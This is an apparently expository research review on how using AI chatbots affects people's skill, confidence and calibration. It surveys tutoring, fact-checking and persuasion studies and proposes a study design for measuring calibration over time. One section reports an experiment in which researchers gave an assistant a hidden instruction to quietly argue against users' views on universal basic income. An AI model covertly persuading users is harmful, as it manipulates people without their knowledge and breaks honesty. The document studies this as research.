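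Students may have learned less because the chatbot did the work for them, but it also made many mistakes. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, reports that the ordinary version gave the right answer only 51% of the time. The researchers had given the tutor version the correct solutions, so its better results could come from its accuracy as well as its hints. A current model would probably make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics. Students took the exam right after practice, so the results do not show how long the harm lasted.

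### Losing skill and losing calibration

These results concern skill, but calibration can change separately. Suppose someone judges 75% of news items correctly and says they are 80% confident in every answer. The table shows three ways they might change after a month of using an AI. In each case, they again give the same confidence for every answer.

| | At the start | Gets worse and knows it | Gets worse without noticing | Keeps their skill but becomes surer |
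|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 75% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Confidence | 80% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | 5 points | 5 points | 20 points | 15 points |
| Calibration error | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.0225 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.2425 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

A person who gets worse and knows it is as well calibrated as before. If they look up anything they are less than 70% sure of, they will now check every item, so they will spend more time but need not end up with false beliefs. With the same rule, someone who gets worse without noticing will check nothing and be wrong 40% of the time. The person in the last column has lost no skill but is worse calibrated than at the start, yet they still have a better Brier score than the person who got worse and knows it.

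Rani and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each judgement on a slider from 0% to 100%, but analysed only the accuracy of the judgements. The published results therefore don't show whether participants' calibration changed.

The researchers have released their data, so others could compare confidence with accuracy for the whole group, but each person judged only four new items per session, far too few to measure individual calibration. Trattner warns that a rating on a confidence slider is not automatically a probability. If the last session's items were harder, the hard-easy effect would probably have raised overconfidence even if the participants hadn't changed.

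Participants' written comments give only a hint about calibration. Rani and colleagues classified 18 of the 67 participants, or 27%, as "Progressive Learners", who were sceptical of the AI at first but later felt that it had taught them to recognise false information. The researchers describe these people as feeling more capable while getting worse, but the decline they cite is the average for all 67 participants. Their categories also overlap, since they quote the same answers from one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence. People can also feel that the AI has taught them something without being too sure of particular answers.

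According to Dolan, students in the mathematics experiment who had used the ordinary chatbot felt they had learned as much as the others, but they did worse on the exam. Those who had used the tutor thought they had done significantly better than the others, but they had not. The first group resembles the person who got worse without noticing, and the second resembles the one who kept their skill but became more confident. The surveys didn't collect probability estimates, so they can't be used to measure how overconfident either group was.

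In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), Li, Bianchi and colleagues found a pattern like the tutor group's among adults playing the board game Othello. One group solved a puzzle with help from GPT-5.5, which the researchers had given the best next move, and another solved it alone. Both groups then played two similar puzzles without AI. The people who had used AI did not reliably do better than those who had worked alone, but they rated their own success higher.

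People may judge their ability partly by how well they do with help. Wu, Belem and colleagues used performance during the hint stage to predict performance on the final test. On average, their predictions were too high for people who had used hints and too low for those who had not. A hint user who judged their own ability that way would become overconfident even if they had lost no skill. The researchers did not ask participants to predict their own scores, so it is unknown whether any made this mistake.

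Other people seem to recognise the downside of relying on AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a chess training study in which students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less, and differences remained weeks after training ended. In interviews, students said they understood that overusing the help would hurt their learning. Their requests still rose from about 5 per game to 11 over 12 weeks, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The students may still have misjudged how well they played, but the interviews suggest that people who learn less because of AI can be at least partly aware of it.

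## Eight weeks of chatbot use with weekly opinion surveys

In the fact-checking study, researchers decided what people discussed with the chatbot and when, but in ordinary use people choose for themselves and may never raise a given subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied persuasion by letting people talk to a chatbot about whatever they liked and surveying their opinions every week. A study of calibration in ordinary use would face many of the same problems.

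### How the experiment worked

The researchers built an assistant with features like ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant by doing paid tasks, such as planning a trip or fact-checking a political claim. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks.

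The control group (1,106 people) kept using the unmodified assistant. The quiet persuasion group (1,422 people) used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was told to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation already touched on topics like jobs, taxes or automation. The open persuasion group (632 people) used the unmodified assistant for eight weeks, then had one conversation, as part of the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

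In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI before and after a short chat. The control and quiet persuasion groups chatted about autumn. The table shows how far opinions moved towards the side the chatbot argued. The last two rows use only the question about a payment of $1,500 a month, with answers treated as votes for or against.

| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
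|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Movement on a 5-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in "votes" | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

A single conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of quiet persuasion. But the comparison favours the single conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it, while they still remembered the arguments. They could also tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so demand effects may account for part of the result. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long each effect lasted, but dropped it because the effect of quiet persuasion was so small. It is therefore unknown how much of the 0.36 effect remained after four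 weeks.

The weekly surveys included only one of the three questions. In the seven surveys during the treatment period, the estimated effect of quiet persuasion stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear sign of growth. These estimates can't rule out a slow build-up. After five weeks, only a third of the quiet persuasion group had come across the topic, compared with 60% by the end. If the effect grew in line with exposure, it would have been about 0.019 at that point, no larger than the standard error of a typical weekly estimate.

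### Being assigned a treatment and receiving it

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the quiet persuasion group to encounter UBI at least once. Only a third had done so after five weeks, so the researchers changed the platform for all three groups. They added an economics story to each user's daily news digest, and then home page suggestions for conversations about money and the economy. Exposure nearly doubled in the remaining three weeks, but the assistant still never mentioned UBI to 40% of the group. It came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

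The figure of 0.034 is therefore the average effect of being assigned to quiet persuasion across everyone in the group, including people who never encountered any. This is called the intention-to-treat effect, and it estimates what would happen if a company gave its users this assistant. The effect of receiving the treatment, meaning the effect of the arguments on people who encountered them, is usually larger.

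Researchers can't measure the effect of receiving a treatment by comparing people who met the topic with people who didn't. Someone who often asks a chatbot about wages and taxes probably differs from someone who asks about recipes, and may have been changing their mind about UBI anyway. Only the assignment was random. The usual solution is to divide the effect of assignment by the difference that assignment made to exposure:

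effect of receiving = effect of assignment / difference in share exposed

Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to quiet persuasion raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067. The researchers got 0.068 using unrounded figures, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.136.

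This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction affected opinions only through those conversations. That may not be quite true, because the assistant sometimes mentioned UBI without clearly taking its assigned side, and those mentions could also have influenced people. If any mention counts as exposure, and few people in the other groups encountered the topic, the divisor should be closer to 0.6, which makes the effect about 0.057. The calculation also assumes that the instruction didn't stop anyone from having such a conversation when they otherwise would have, which seems safe.

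On either figure, the rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the gap between quiet and open persuasion. Adjusting for exposure doubles the effect, but only to about a fifth of 0.36. The arguments were also much weaker. In a typical conversation where the assistant raised UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Having more of these brief mentions didn't seem to increase the effect. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would find an opening. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

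Participants in the quiet persuasion group rated the assistant about 0.12 points more biased on a 5-point scale than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. They trusted it about as much as the other groups did.

### An effect that faded

Before the main experiment, the researchers also ran a side experiment with an assigned topic. During the third week, they paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. They instructed the assistant to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and to give the other half a balanced account.

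The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations in favour of social media. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101. Chance could just about explain that decline, but by about nine weeks the effect had shrunk to 0.03 and was no longer statistically significant. The reductions in conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, lasted two months, so researchers can't assume that an immediate change will last or that it will fade.

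One of the five questions in the side experiment, whether scientists agree that social media is harmful for mental health, was close to a question of fact, since researchers could check it by surveying scientists. People who had talked to the one-sided assistant agreed less that they do, by 0.19 standard deviations at first and by about 0.1 eight weeks later. But the researchers had no answer key, and participants rated their agreement instead of stating a probability, so it is unclear whether the change made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

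The effect of quiet persuasion may also have faded, since many people saw the arguments weeks before the final survey. Among the 24% of respondents who had a conversation with an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the survey, the effect of assignment was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. This is weaker evidence than the side experiment, because the researchers chose this group after seeing the data and based it on what people did after assignment.

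### How rare subjects dilute a study of calibration

Most of the experiments in earlier sections assigned people a conversation or a set of questions. The UK AI Security Institute, which has run some of the largest studies of AI persuasion, notes that it is unclear whether people would hold such long, fact-filled conversations outside an experiment. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no real-world evidence of AI persuasion as strong as that found in studies. Such persuasion would be hard to observe even if it existed, because conversations with chatbots are private. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is better evidence because they randomly assigned people to groups and had a record of every conversation.

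The same gap could exist for calibration. A chatbot could make people 20 points more overconfident about a subject they were told to discuss and still have a tiny effect on their beliefs in general, because most subjects rarely come up. On the researchers' platform, about one conversation in 2,500 concerned abortion. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one week that autumn, about 0.51% of US conversations in the consumer app for its model Claude were about elections or voting. Participants in the experiment averaged 64 conversations each during the treatment period, so at that rate there would be about one conversation about elections for every three people. Timing also matters. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was over 5% on Election Day.

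Suppose that using an AI makes people 10 points more overconfident about subjects they have discussed with it and changes nothing else. Researchers then give them a 100-question test on which they have discussed an average of five of the subjects. Average overconfidence rises by only

0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points

and the study would probably find no effect. That would be a fair summary of what AI use did to people's beliefs across the whole test, but it would hide a large effect on the beliefs that people had asked about.

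Testing people only on what they discussed would be a problem because the comparison group has no AI conversations to draw questions from, and people tend to ask about things they are unsure of. Velez and colleagues predicted openings from earlier conversations. Researchers could similarly use what people in every group asked before random assignment to choose each person's test topics.

Dilution matters less if AI use changes how sure people are in general. In the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own predictions stayed closer to the AI's confidence after the AI was removed. Such a change should show up on almost any set of questions, including ones nobody has discussed.

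The experiment also shows that surveying the same people every week is feasible. Each weekly analysis included between 2,328 and 2,668 of the 3,160 participants, and 81% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to have distorted the results. But the participants were unusually willing. The researchers invited 4.97 million voters, enrolled 4,423, and randomly assigned only those who had stayed active for the first few weeks.

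Repeated surveys also made the results more precise. The researchers had up to six ratings of UBI from each person before the treatment began, so they could adjust for each person's starting opinion. Without this and the other adjustments, the standard error on the main result would have been roughly twice as large. A study of calibration could also gain precision by testing people more than once before giving them the AI, though the gain would probably be smaller because scores on short tests vary more by luck than opinions do.

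The results do not show whether anyone became better or worse calibrated. The survey asked how much people agreed that the government should provide a basic income, a question with no correct answer, and did not ask how sure they were. The assistant also had instructions to persuade, unlike ordinary assistants. Every participant used an AI throughout, so even a perfect measure of calibration would not have shown the effect of eight weeks of ordinary use.

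### Four weekly conversations about one subject

An average opinion can stay the same while people become surer of it. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset released in April 2026, comes closer to tracking this. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults had one conversation a week for four weeks, 3,080 in total. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each person discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, and kept the same subject every week. The researchers told the models never to let anyone change the subject, so dilution by other topics was not a problem.

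After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, a companion analysis by Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), found that people who started out highly convinced mostly stayed that way, while reports of changed opinions varied more. They suggest treating these reports as a sense of having been influenced, not as a measure of lasting change. The UBI surveys measured change more directly by asking the same question about UBI each week.

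Researchers can use these data to follow one person's conviction over four weeks and to compare people who talked to different models. They can't tell how the conversations affected conviction, because the study had no group without AI and participants didn't rate their conviction before the first conversation. The phrase "initial arguments" in the question is also ambiguous. Participants began every session by writing at least 50 words about their position, so by the third week the phrase could mean the arguments they wrote that day or those from the first week. Ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, which suggests that many people were not using the scale as a probability.

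The transcripts might still support a rough test of discrimination. Climate change and health misinformation involve many factual claims, so researchers could check the claims in each person's opening message and see whether people with more accurate arguments were more convinced of them. They could not measure calibration, because one rating covers a whole set of arguments. Participants also may not have written all of the text themselves. One sample answer in the paper, presented as a participant's current view of climate change, reads like a passage copied from a reference page and includes a bulleted list of causes.

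Dropout was also much higher than in the UBI experiment. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations, and the dataset excludes the rest. If people who felt less sure of their views were more likely to quit, conviction would be higher in the dataset than among everyone who started.

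## A study design that would measure calibration over time

None of the studies so far combined repeated tests of the same people, probabilities that could be checked against the facts, and a randomly assigned comparison group that took the same tests without AI. Trattner, who pointed out that the fact-checking study lacked such a comparison group, has proposed a protocol that comes close to this design. He designed it mainly to measure how accurately people judge claims, but most of it also works for measuring calibration.

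### Two effects to measure

Trattner's protocol separates what an AI contributes while people have it from what it leaves behind. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) covers what it leaves behind. It compares how well people judge new claims, some time later and without the AI, after two kinds of practice:

ETE = average of [Y_later(c) − Y_later(k)]

c and k are the two kinds of practice, such as using an AI and working alone, and Y is 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one. One person can't have both practice histories, so researchers assign people to c or k at random and compare the group averages.

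The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) compares performance with and without the AI at one moment, among people who have had the same practice:

TRC = average of [Y_now(with AI) − Y_now(without AI)]

Despite its name, a positive TRC doesn't mean that anyone has lost a skill. It means only that the AI is currently useful.

Calibration error belongs to a set of answers, so researchers would calculate it for each group and then subtract. If C is a group's calibration error,

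ETE for calibration = C_later(c) − C_later(k)

TRC for calibration = C_now(with AI) − C_now(without AI)

Lower calibration error is better, so the signs reverse. A positive ETE now means that practice c left people worse calibrated than practice k did. In the invented results below, everyone in the same row gives the same confidence for every answer.

| | Share right | Confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration error |
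|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI users, with the AI | 85% | 90% | 5 points | 0.0025 |
| AI users, without the AI | 65% | 80% | 15 points | 0.0225 |
| Two weeks later: AI users | 65% | 80% | 15 points | 0.0225 |
| Two weeks later: practised alone | 70% | 75% | 5 points | 0.0025 |
| Two weeks later: unrelated activity | 65% | 75% | 10 points | 0.01 |

The AI raises accuracy by 20 points while people have it, but two weeks later its users are exactly as accurate as people who did an unrelated activity. Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan". The AI also improves calibration while it is available (TRC of −0.02), but its users are later worse calibrated than people who did the unrelated activity (ETE of +0.0125) or practised alone (ETE of +0.02). A study that measured only accuracy would miss the harm relative to the unrelated activity.

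Chance inflates a person's calibration error when they give only a few dozen answers, so researchers should calculate calibration error from each group's pooled answers and use signed overconfidence as the main outcome. Trattner's original formulas apply to this outcome if p − y replaces Y, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Groups and schedule

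Trattner proposes four groups. In the first, an AI gives its verdict straight away. In the second, the AI first shows evidence and asks for the person's own judgement. The third group checks similar claims without AI, and the fourth spends the same amount of time on something unrelated.

To find out what ordinary conversations do, researchers could use one AI group and three comparison groups:

- People in the AI group take their questions to a current assistant, which makes its usual mistakes. In Trattner's own study the AI was always right, so it could not show how people cope with wrong advice.
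- The web search group looks up the same kinds of question with AI summaries switched off. Any difference from the AI group then comes from the AI and not merely from having looked things up.
- The practice group works through similar questions alone, without seeing the answers. Feedback can improve calibration by itself, and AI users don't normally get any.
- The no-AI group does something unrelated, which shows how people change when they only take the tests.

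Trattner's evidence-first AI would be a useful fifth group for testing a possible remedy. In his study, 552 Americans judged ten practice claims with an evidence-first AI, with an answer-first AI, or by checking sources themselves. A median of eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without the AI. The odds of a right answer were about 21% lower after the evidence-first version than after the answer-first one, but the confidence interval just included no difference and was too wide to show that the two versions were equally good. Because no group did an unrelated activity instead of the practice, the results can't establish whether anyone learned anything.

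A schedule might look like this:

| Week | What participants do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone takes a first test without AI |
| 2–9 | Each group does its activity twice a week |
| 5 | Unassisted test |
| 9 | A random half of each group takes an extra test, during which AI users have the assistant for a random half of the questions |
| 11 | Main unassisted test |
| 19 | Last unassisted test |

The extra test in week 9 measures the TRC. Participants get the AI's help on randomly chosen questions, which avoids the problem in Trattner's study, where the unaided claims always came last. Only half of each group takes this test, because it gives AI users more advice and everyone more practice, and either could affect later results.

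Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days before the main unassisted test, so that researchers don't mistake a brief reaction to losing the AI for a lasting change. By week 19 many people in the comparison groups will be using AI again, so the final test measures the lasting effect of eight weeks of assigned use, not of continuous use.

### When people already use AI

Many people now use AI every day and would not give it up for eight weeks. Those who would are probably unusual. Researchers could instead encourage a random half of participants to use an assistant more, for example by paying them to ask it their everyday factual questions, and leave the other half alone.

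As in the study of quiet persuasion, researchers would then divide the difference in calibration between the two halves by the difference in use. Suppose encouragement raises the share of regular users from 50% to 80%. If regular use makes people 3 points more overconfident, the two halves will differ by only 0.9 points.

This estimate applies to people whose habits the payment changed, not to those who would have used AI anyway. It would also be misleading if the payment made people take the tests more seriously. Paying both halves the same total for different activities would reduce that risk.

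### Which questions to ask

Each test could have 30 factual claims and 10 forecasts. Half of the claims should be true, so nobody can do well by rejecting everything. People state the probability that each claim is true or that each forecast event will happen. A reply of 20% to a claim counts as 80% confidence that it is false. People who would normally say "I don't know" still give a probability, but can tick a box to say they would rather not answer.

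For each person and each test, a computer draws a different random set of claims from a large bank. If everyone got the same set each week, a harder set in a later week would look like growing overconfidence. The bank has to be large because, as Trattner notes, collecting more answers per claim can't fully make up for having too few claims.

The test should cover both subjects people have discussed with the AI and subjects they haven't. To stop people from discussing only what they are already unsure of, researchers can have everyone list ten subjects that interest them before forming the groups. A computer then picks five at random. AI users discuss those five with the assistant, the search group looks them up, and the practice group works on questions about them. Everyone's test has 15 new claims about the chosen five and 15 about the other five.

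The difference between the AI and no-AI groups on the chosen subjects shows the effect of discussing a subject with an AI, and the difference on the other subjects shows whether a change in confidence extends to them. The overall effect of AI use on a person's beliefs also depends on how often they choose to discuss each subject, which neither difference measures.

New claims about a discussed subject can closely resemble something the AI explained. Trattner therefore sorts claims by how far they are from the practice material. Near claims involve the same subject and the same kind of evidence. Intermediate claims involve the same subject but a different kind of evidence. Far claims involve a different subject, but the same way of checking would work. Improvement only on near claims would suggest that people had learned some facts, while improvement that extended to far claims would suggest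 better judgement.

Forecasts have an advantage over claims because nobody can look up the answer to a question such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates before a certain date. But everyone forecasts the same few events, so a thousand people who forecast ten events provide 10,000 probabilities but only ten outcomes. If one surprising event makes everyone look overconfident, it affects all the groups, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the overall figure.

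### Getting people to state honest probabilities

Under the Brier score, people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. But if researchers pay more for better scores, cautious people may prefer to say 50%, because that earns the same amount whatever the answer is. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) describes a way to avoid this problem. A person wins a fixed prize if their Brier score, where lower is better, is below a number drawn at random, so a better score raises their chance of winning instead of the size of the payment.

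With the Brier score, someone who says that an event has probability q wins the prize with probability

1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens

1 − q² if it doesn't

Someone who believes the probability is 80% and says so has a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't. Their overall chance is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%, higher than any other answer would give them. Because they can only win or not win, even a very cautious person should, in theory, choose the answer with the best overall chance of winning.

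Many people misreport probabilities even when a scoring rule rewards honest answers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students who had been told the right probability. For example, the researchers told students that there was an 8 in 10 chance of having picked the red urn, then asked how likely it was that the urn was red. 41.5% of replies differed from the stated probability when a screen showed the chance of winning for each possible reply, compared with 21.7% when the researchers said only that honest answers gave the best chance of winning.

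With the full details, the wrong answers also tended towards 50%. The numbers on the screen make this tempting. Someone who says 70% when the true chance is 80% raises their chance of winning in the unlikely case from 36% to 51%, while their overall chance falls by one percentage point. One participant explained that staying at 50% meant a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that online participants made larger errors under this rule than when they stated their beliefs with no reward for accuracy.

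This bias could hide the effect a calibration study is meant to measure. If someone is 90% sure, says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, they look perfectly calibrated although they are overconfident by 10 points. The bias can also shrink differences between groups. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition, men were again more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the payment details, but not when they did.

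The safest approach is probably to use the payment rule, tell participants that honest answers give them the best chance of winning, and provide the formula only on request. When Danz and colleagues did this with one group, only one of 60 people asked for the formula. Participants also shouldn't see their chance of winning after each question, because that feedback taught people the payment rule and increased wrong replies from 22% to 34% over one session.

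Each test could also include two questions with known odds, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag with eight red balls and two blue ones. If one group's answers to these drift towards 50%, its other probabilities are suspect too. A prize for good answers also gives people a reason to look things up, so researchers need time limits and some way to detect outside help.

### A test that needs no answer key

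Some questions that people discuss with an AI won't have a known answer before the study ends. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test of whether people revise their beliefs about such questions sensibly. It compares the movement in a person's probability with the reduction in their uncertainty.

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the stated probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, take a single change from p to r. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

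(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

A person who follows Bayes' rule can't expect their next belief to be higher or lower than their present one, because they would then have a reason to change their present belief now. So p − r averages to zero, and the whole expression does too.

Suppose someone gives a claim probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8 over four tests. Each change is 0.3, so movement is 3 × 0.3² = 0.27. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.09. Their beliefs have moved three times as much as their final certainty seems to justify.

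This doesn't prove that the person made a mistake, because they may have met good evidence that happened to point in different directions. Suppose someone is justifiably 80% sure, and new evidence has a one in four chance of lowering their belief to 50% and a three in four chance of raising it to 90%, which averages 80%. If their belief falls, movement is 0.09 and uncertainty rises by 0.09. If it rises, movement is 0.01 and uncertainty falls by 0.07. Movement doesn't equal the reduction in uncertainty in either case, but across many such people both average 0.03.

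One person's figures are therefore informative only in extreme cases. Augenblick and Rabin use their simplest bound to show that someone who starts at 50% and follows Bayes' rule has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5. To exceed 5, the person in the example would have to switch between 50% and 80% at least 56 times. Averages over many people are much more sensitive, but Augenblick and Rabin recommend using them only if total movement across the dataset is at least 3.

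The test has been useful with real forecasts, including repeated predictions by over 3,000 people about nearly 300 world events. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. In an AI study, too much movement would suggest that people were overreacting to each conversation, while too little would suggest that they were growing surer without enough evidence, which could happen with an agreeable chatbot. The AI group may receive much more information than the others, but average movement should still equal the average reduction in uncertainty in every group.

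Careless answers can also produce excess movement. If people's replies vary at random around their real belief by about 5 points, the excess grows by 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 for each change. That would make movement look 50% too large for someone whose belief really moves 10 points three times. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a survey of the wages people expected to be offered and found that movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that careless answers alone are unlikely to explain this, but with a ratio that high, researchers should compare groups instead of relying on one group's figure.

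The test also can't detect mistakes in changes that start from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Someone who jumped from 50% to 80% on every claim for no reason would pass. People can also pass while being badly wrong if they respond sensibly to misleading evidence. So the test can reveal a problem on questions without known answers, but passing it doesn't show that people are well calibrated.

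### How many people the study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 3 points in overconfidence between two groups. People differ in how overconfident they are, and a plausible figure for that spread is a standard deviation of 0.12. Luck adds to the spread. If people get 70% of 40 questions right, the total variance is

0.12² + (0.7 × 0.3)/40 = 0.0144 + 0.00525 = 0.01965

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs about

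2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.01965 / 0.03² ≈ 343

people. Longer tests would help only a little. With 80 questions each group would still need about 300 people, and even with unlimited questions it would need 250, because people would still differ from one another. Much shorter tests are costly, since with 10 questions each group would need about 620.

The first test, taken before participants are assigned to groups, reduces the number of people the study needs. If overconfidence on that test has a correlation of 0.5 with overconfidence on the main one, adjusting for it reduces the variance by 0.5², or a quarter. Each group then needs about 257 people. If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers have to recruit 257/0.8, or about 321 per group, which is nearly 1,300 people for the four groups.

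A correlation of 0.5 seems realistic. Because of luck, two 40-question tests would correlate at only about 0.73 even if nobody's true overconfidence changed. The other assumptions are less certain, and Trattner recommends simulating the whole study with pilot data before deciding its size.

Some of the other comparisons need more people. Detecting the same 3-point difference on the 15 claims about discussed subjects would take about 495 people per group without a baseline adjustment, though the effect on those subjects may well be larger. In the encouragement design, if encouragement changes the behaviour of only 30% of people, the required number rises by a factor of 1/0.3², from 257 to nearly 2,900 per group.

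Researchers should also decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. With 257 people in each group, the 90% confidence interval would extend about 1.8 points either side of the estimate. Researchers could conclude that any effect is smaller than 3 points only if the whole interval lay between −3 and 3, which would require an estimate within about 1.2 points of zero.

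### Surveys that change the people who take them

Taking a test repeatedly can change the beliefs it is supposed to measure. Kim and Binder (2023) found that repeat participants in a survey of inflation expectations became less uncertain about inflation, perhaps because the survey had prompted them to find out more. People can also become surer of an answer just by repeating it. Participants should therefore see each factual claim only once and not learn the answers until the study ends. However, they have to forecast some events more than once, because the movement test needs several probabilities for the same event.

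Confidence can also change within a single test. *Confidence in Context* reports seven studies, with 5,484 people in total, in which confidence fell over a series of numerical estimates. Randomizing the question order for each person prevents this decline from being mistaken for a difference between kinds of question.

Since every group takes the same tests, any effect the tests have on all groups equally should cancel out in the comparison. But being asked "how sure are you?" 40 times might make AI users more careful in their conversations, and then the study would underestimate AI's effect on people who never take such tests. To check, researchers could have a random quarter of each group take only the main test in week 11. If the difference between AI users and others is larger in that quarter, the additional tests reduced the measured effect in the rest of the study.

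### Drop-out and new models

To handle drop-out, Trattner advises estimating the effect for everyone originally assigned, reporting losses separately for each group, and calculating how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose AI users who stay are 3 points more overconfident than the comparison group, and a fifth of each group has left. The overall difference would be zero only if the AI users who left were 12 points less overconfident than the people who left the comparison group. That is one standard deviation in the opposite direction, so modest drop-out would be unlikely to reverse the result. It could more easily hide a smaller effect, or create a false one if many more people left one group than another.

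The assistant may change during a study that lasts several months. Researchers could keep the same version throughout, which would make the results easier to interpret but possibly out of date by the time they appear. Or they could let it update as usual and measure the effect of the product ordinary users had. A good compromise would be to randomly assign half of the AI group to each. Starting batches of participants a few weeks apart would also help, because an update would then reach some people in their second week and others in their sixth. In either case, researchers should record every version and test its accuracy on the study's questions.

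### Longer studies and simulated users

Even 19 weeks may be too short. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that some effects of AI build up over many conversations and can't be seen in any one of them. Its example is a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times, which might be curiosity in a single conversation but could be a warning sign over ten weekly ones. Overconfidence could build up similarly, through many increases that are each too small to detect.

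Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of studying long-term effects. Randomised trials can show what causes a change, but they usually last only weeks, people drop out, and participants may behave differently because they know they are being recorded. Studies of real conversations capture natural behaviour on a large scale, but can't easily separate the effect of AI from everything else in people's lives, and companies own most of the data. Simulated users, played by language models, are cheap and put nobody at risk, but they become less realistic as the simulated period gets longer.

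A trial and records of real conversations work best together for measuring calibration. Researchers could use the records to estimate how often people raise each subject and how often the AI is wrong about it, then weight the trial's results accordingly. The records can't replace the trial, because people rarely tell a chatbot how likely they think something is.

Simulated users would be most valuable if they could stand in for people over months or years. KnowSim (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more sophisticated attempts. It represents a topic as a network of ideas, some of which a person has to understand before others. A simulated user starts out unaware of some ideas, struggling with others and familiar with the rest. After each of the assistant's replies, fixed rules determine which ideas the user has absorbed, based on how well the assistant explained them and how much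 it explained at once.

The researchers compared KnowSim with 705 conversations between real people and AI assistants. When people's results clearly differed between two assistants, KnowSim's results favoured the same one in 73% of cases for mathematics and 74% for questions from professional fields. They matched people's results in every such case for beginners in mathematics, but no more often than chance for people with intermediate knowledge.

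KnowSim measures what Lee and colleagues call "information calibration", which is how well an assistant matches its explanations to what the user already knows. The simulated users don't state probabilities. They also never forget what they learn during a conversation, so KnowSim can't simulate someone who remembers an answer but forgets their doubts about it. The researchers warn against using it as a substitute for studies of people.

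Other simulations have trouble reproducing how people rely on AI. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, asked language models to make a choice that people had made in an earlier experiment, between using an AI's answer and looking the answer up. In their main test, even the best model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance varied between subjects were off by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming no variation. The models were older ones with downloadable weights, so newer ones might do better.

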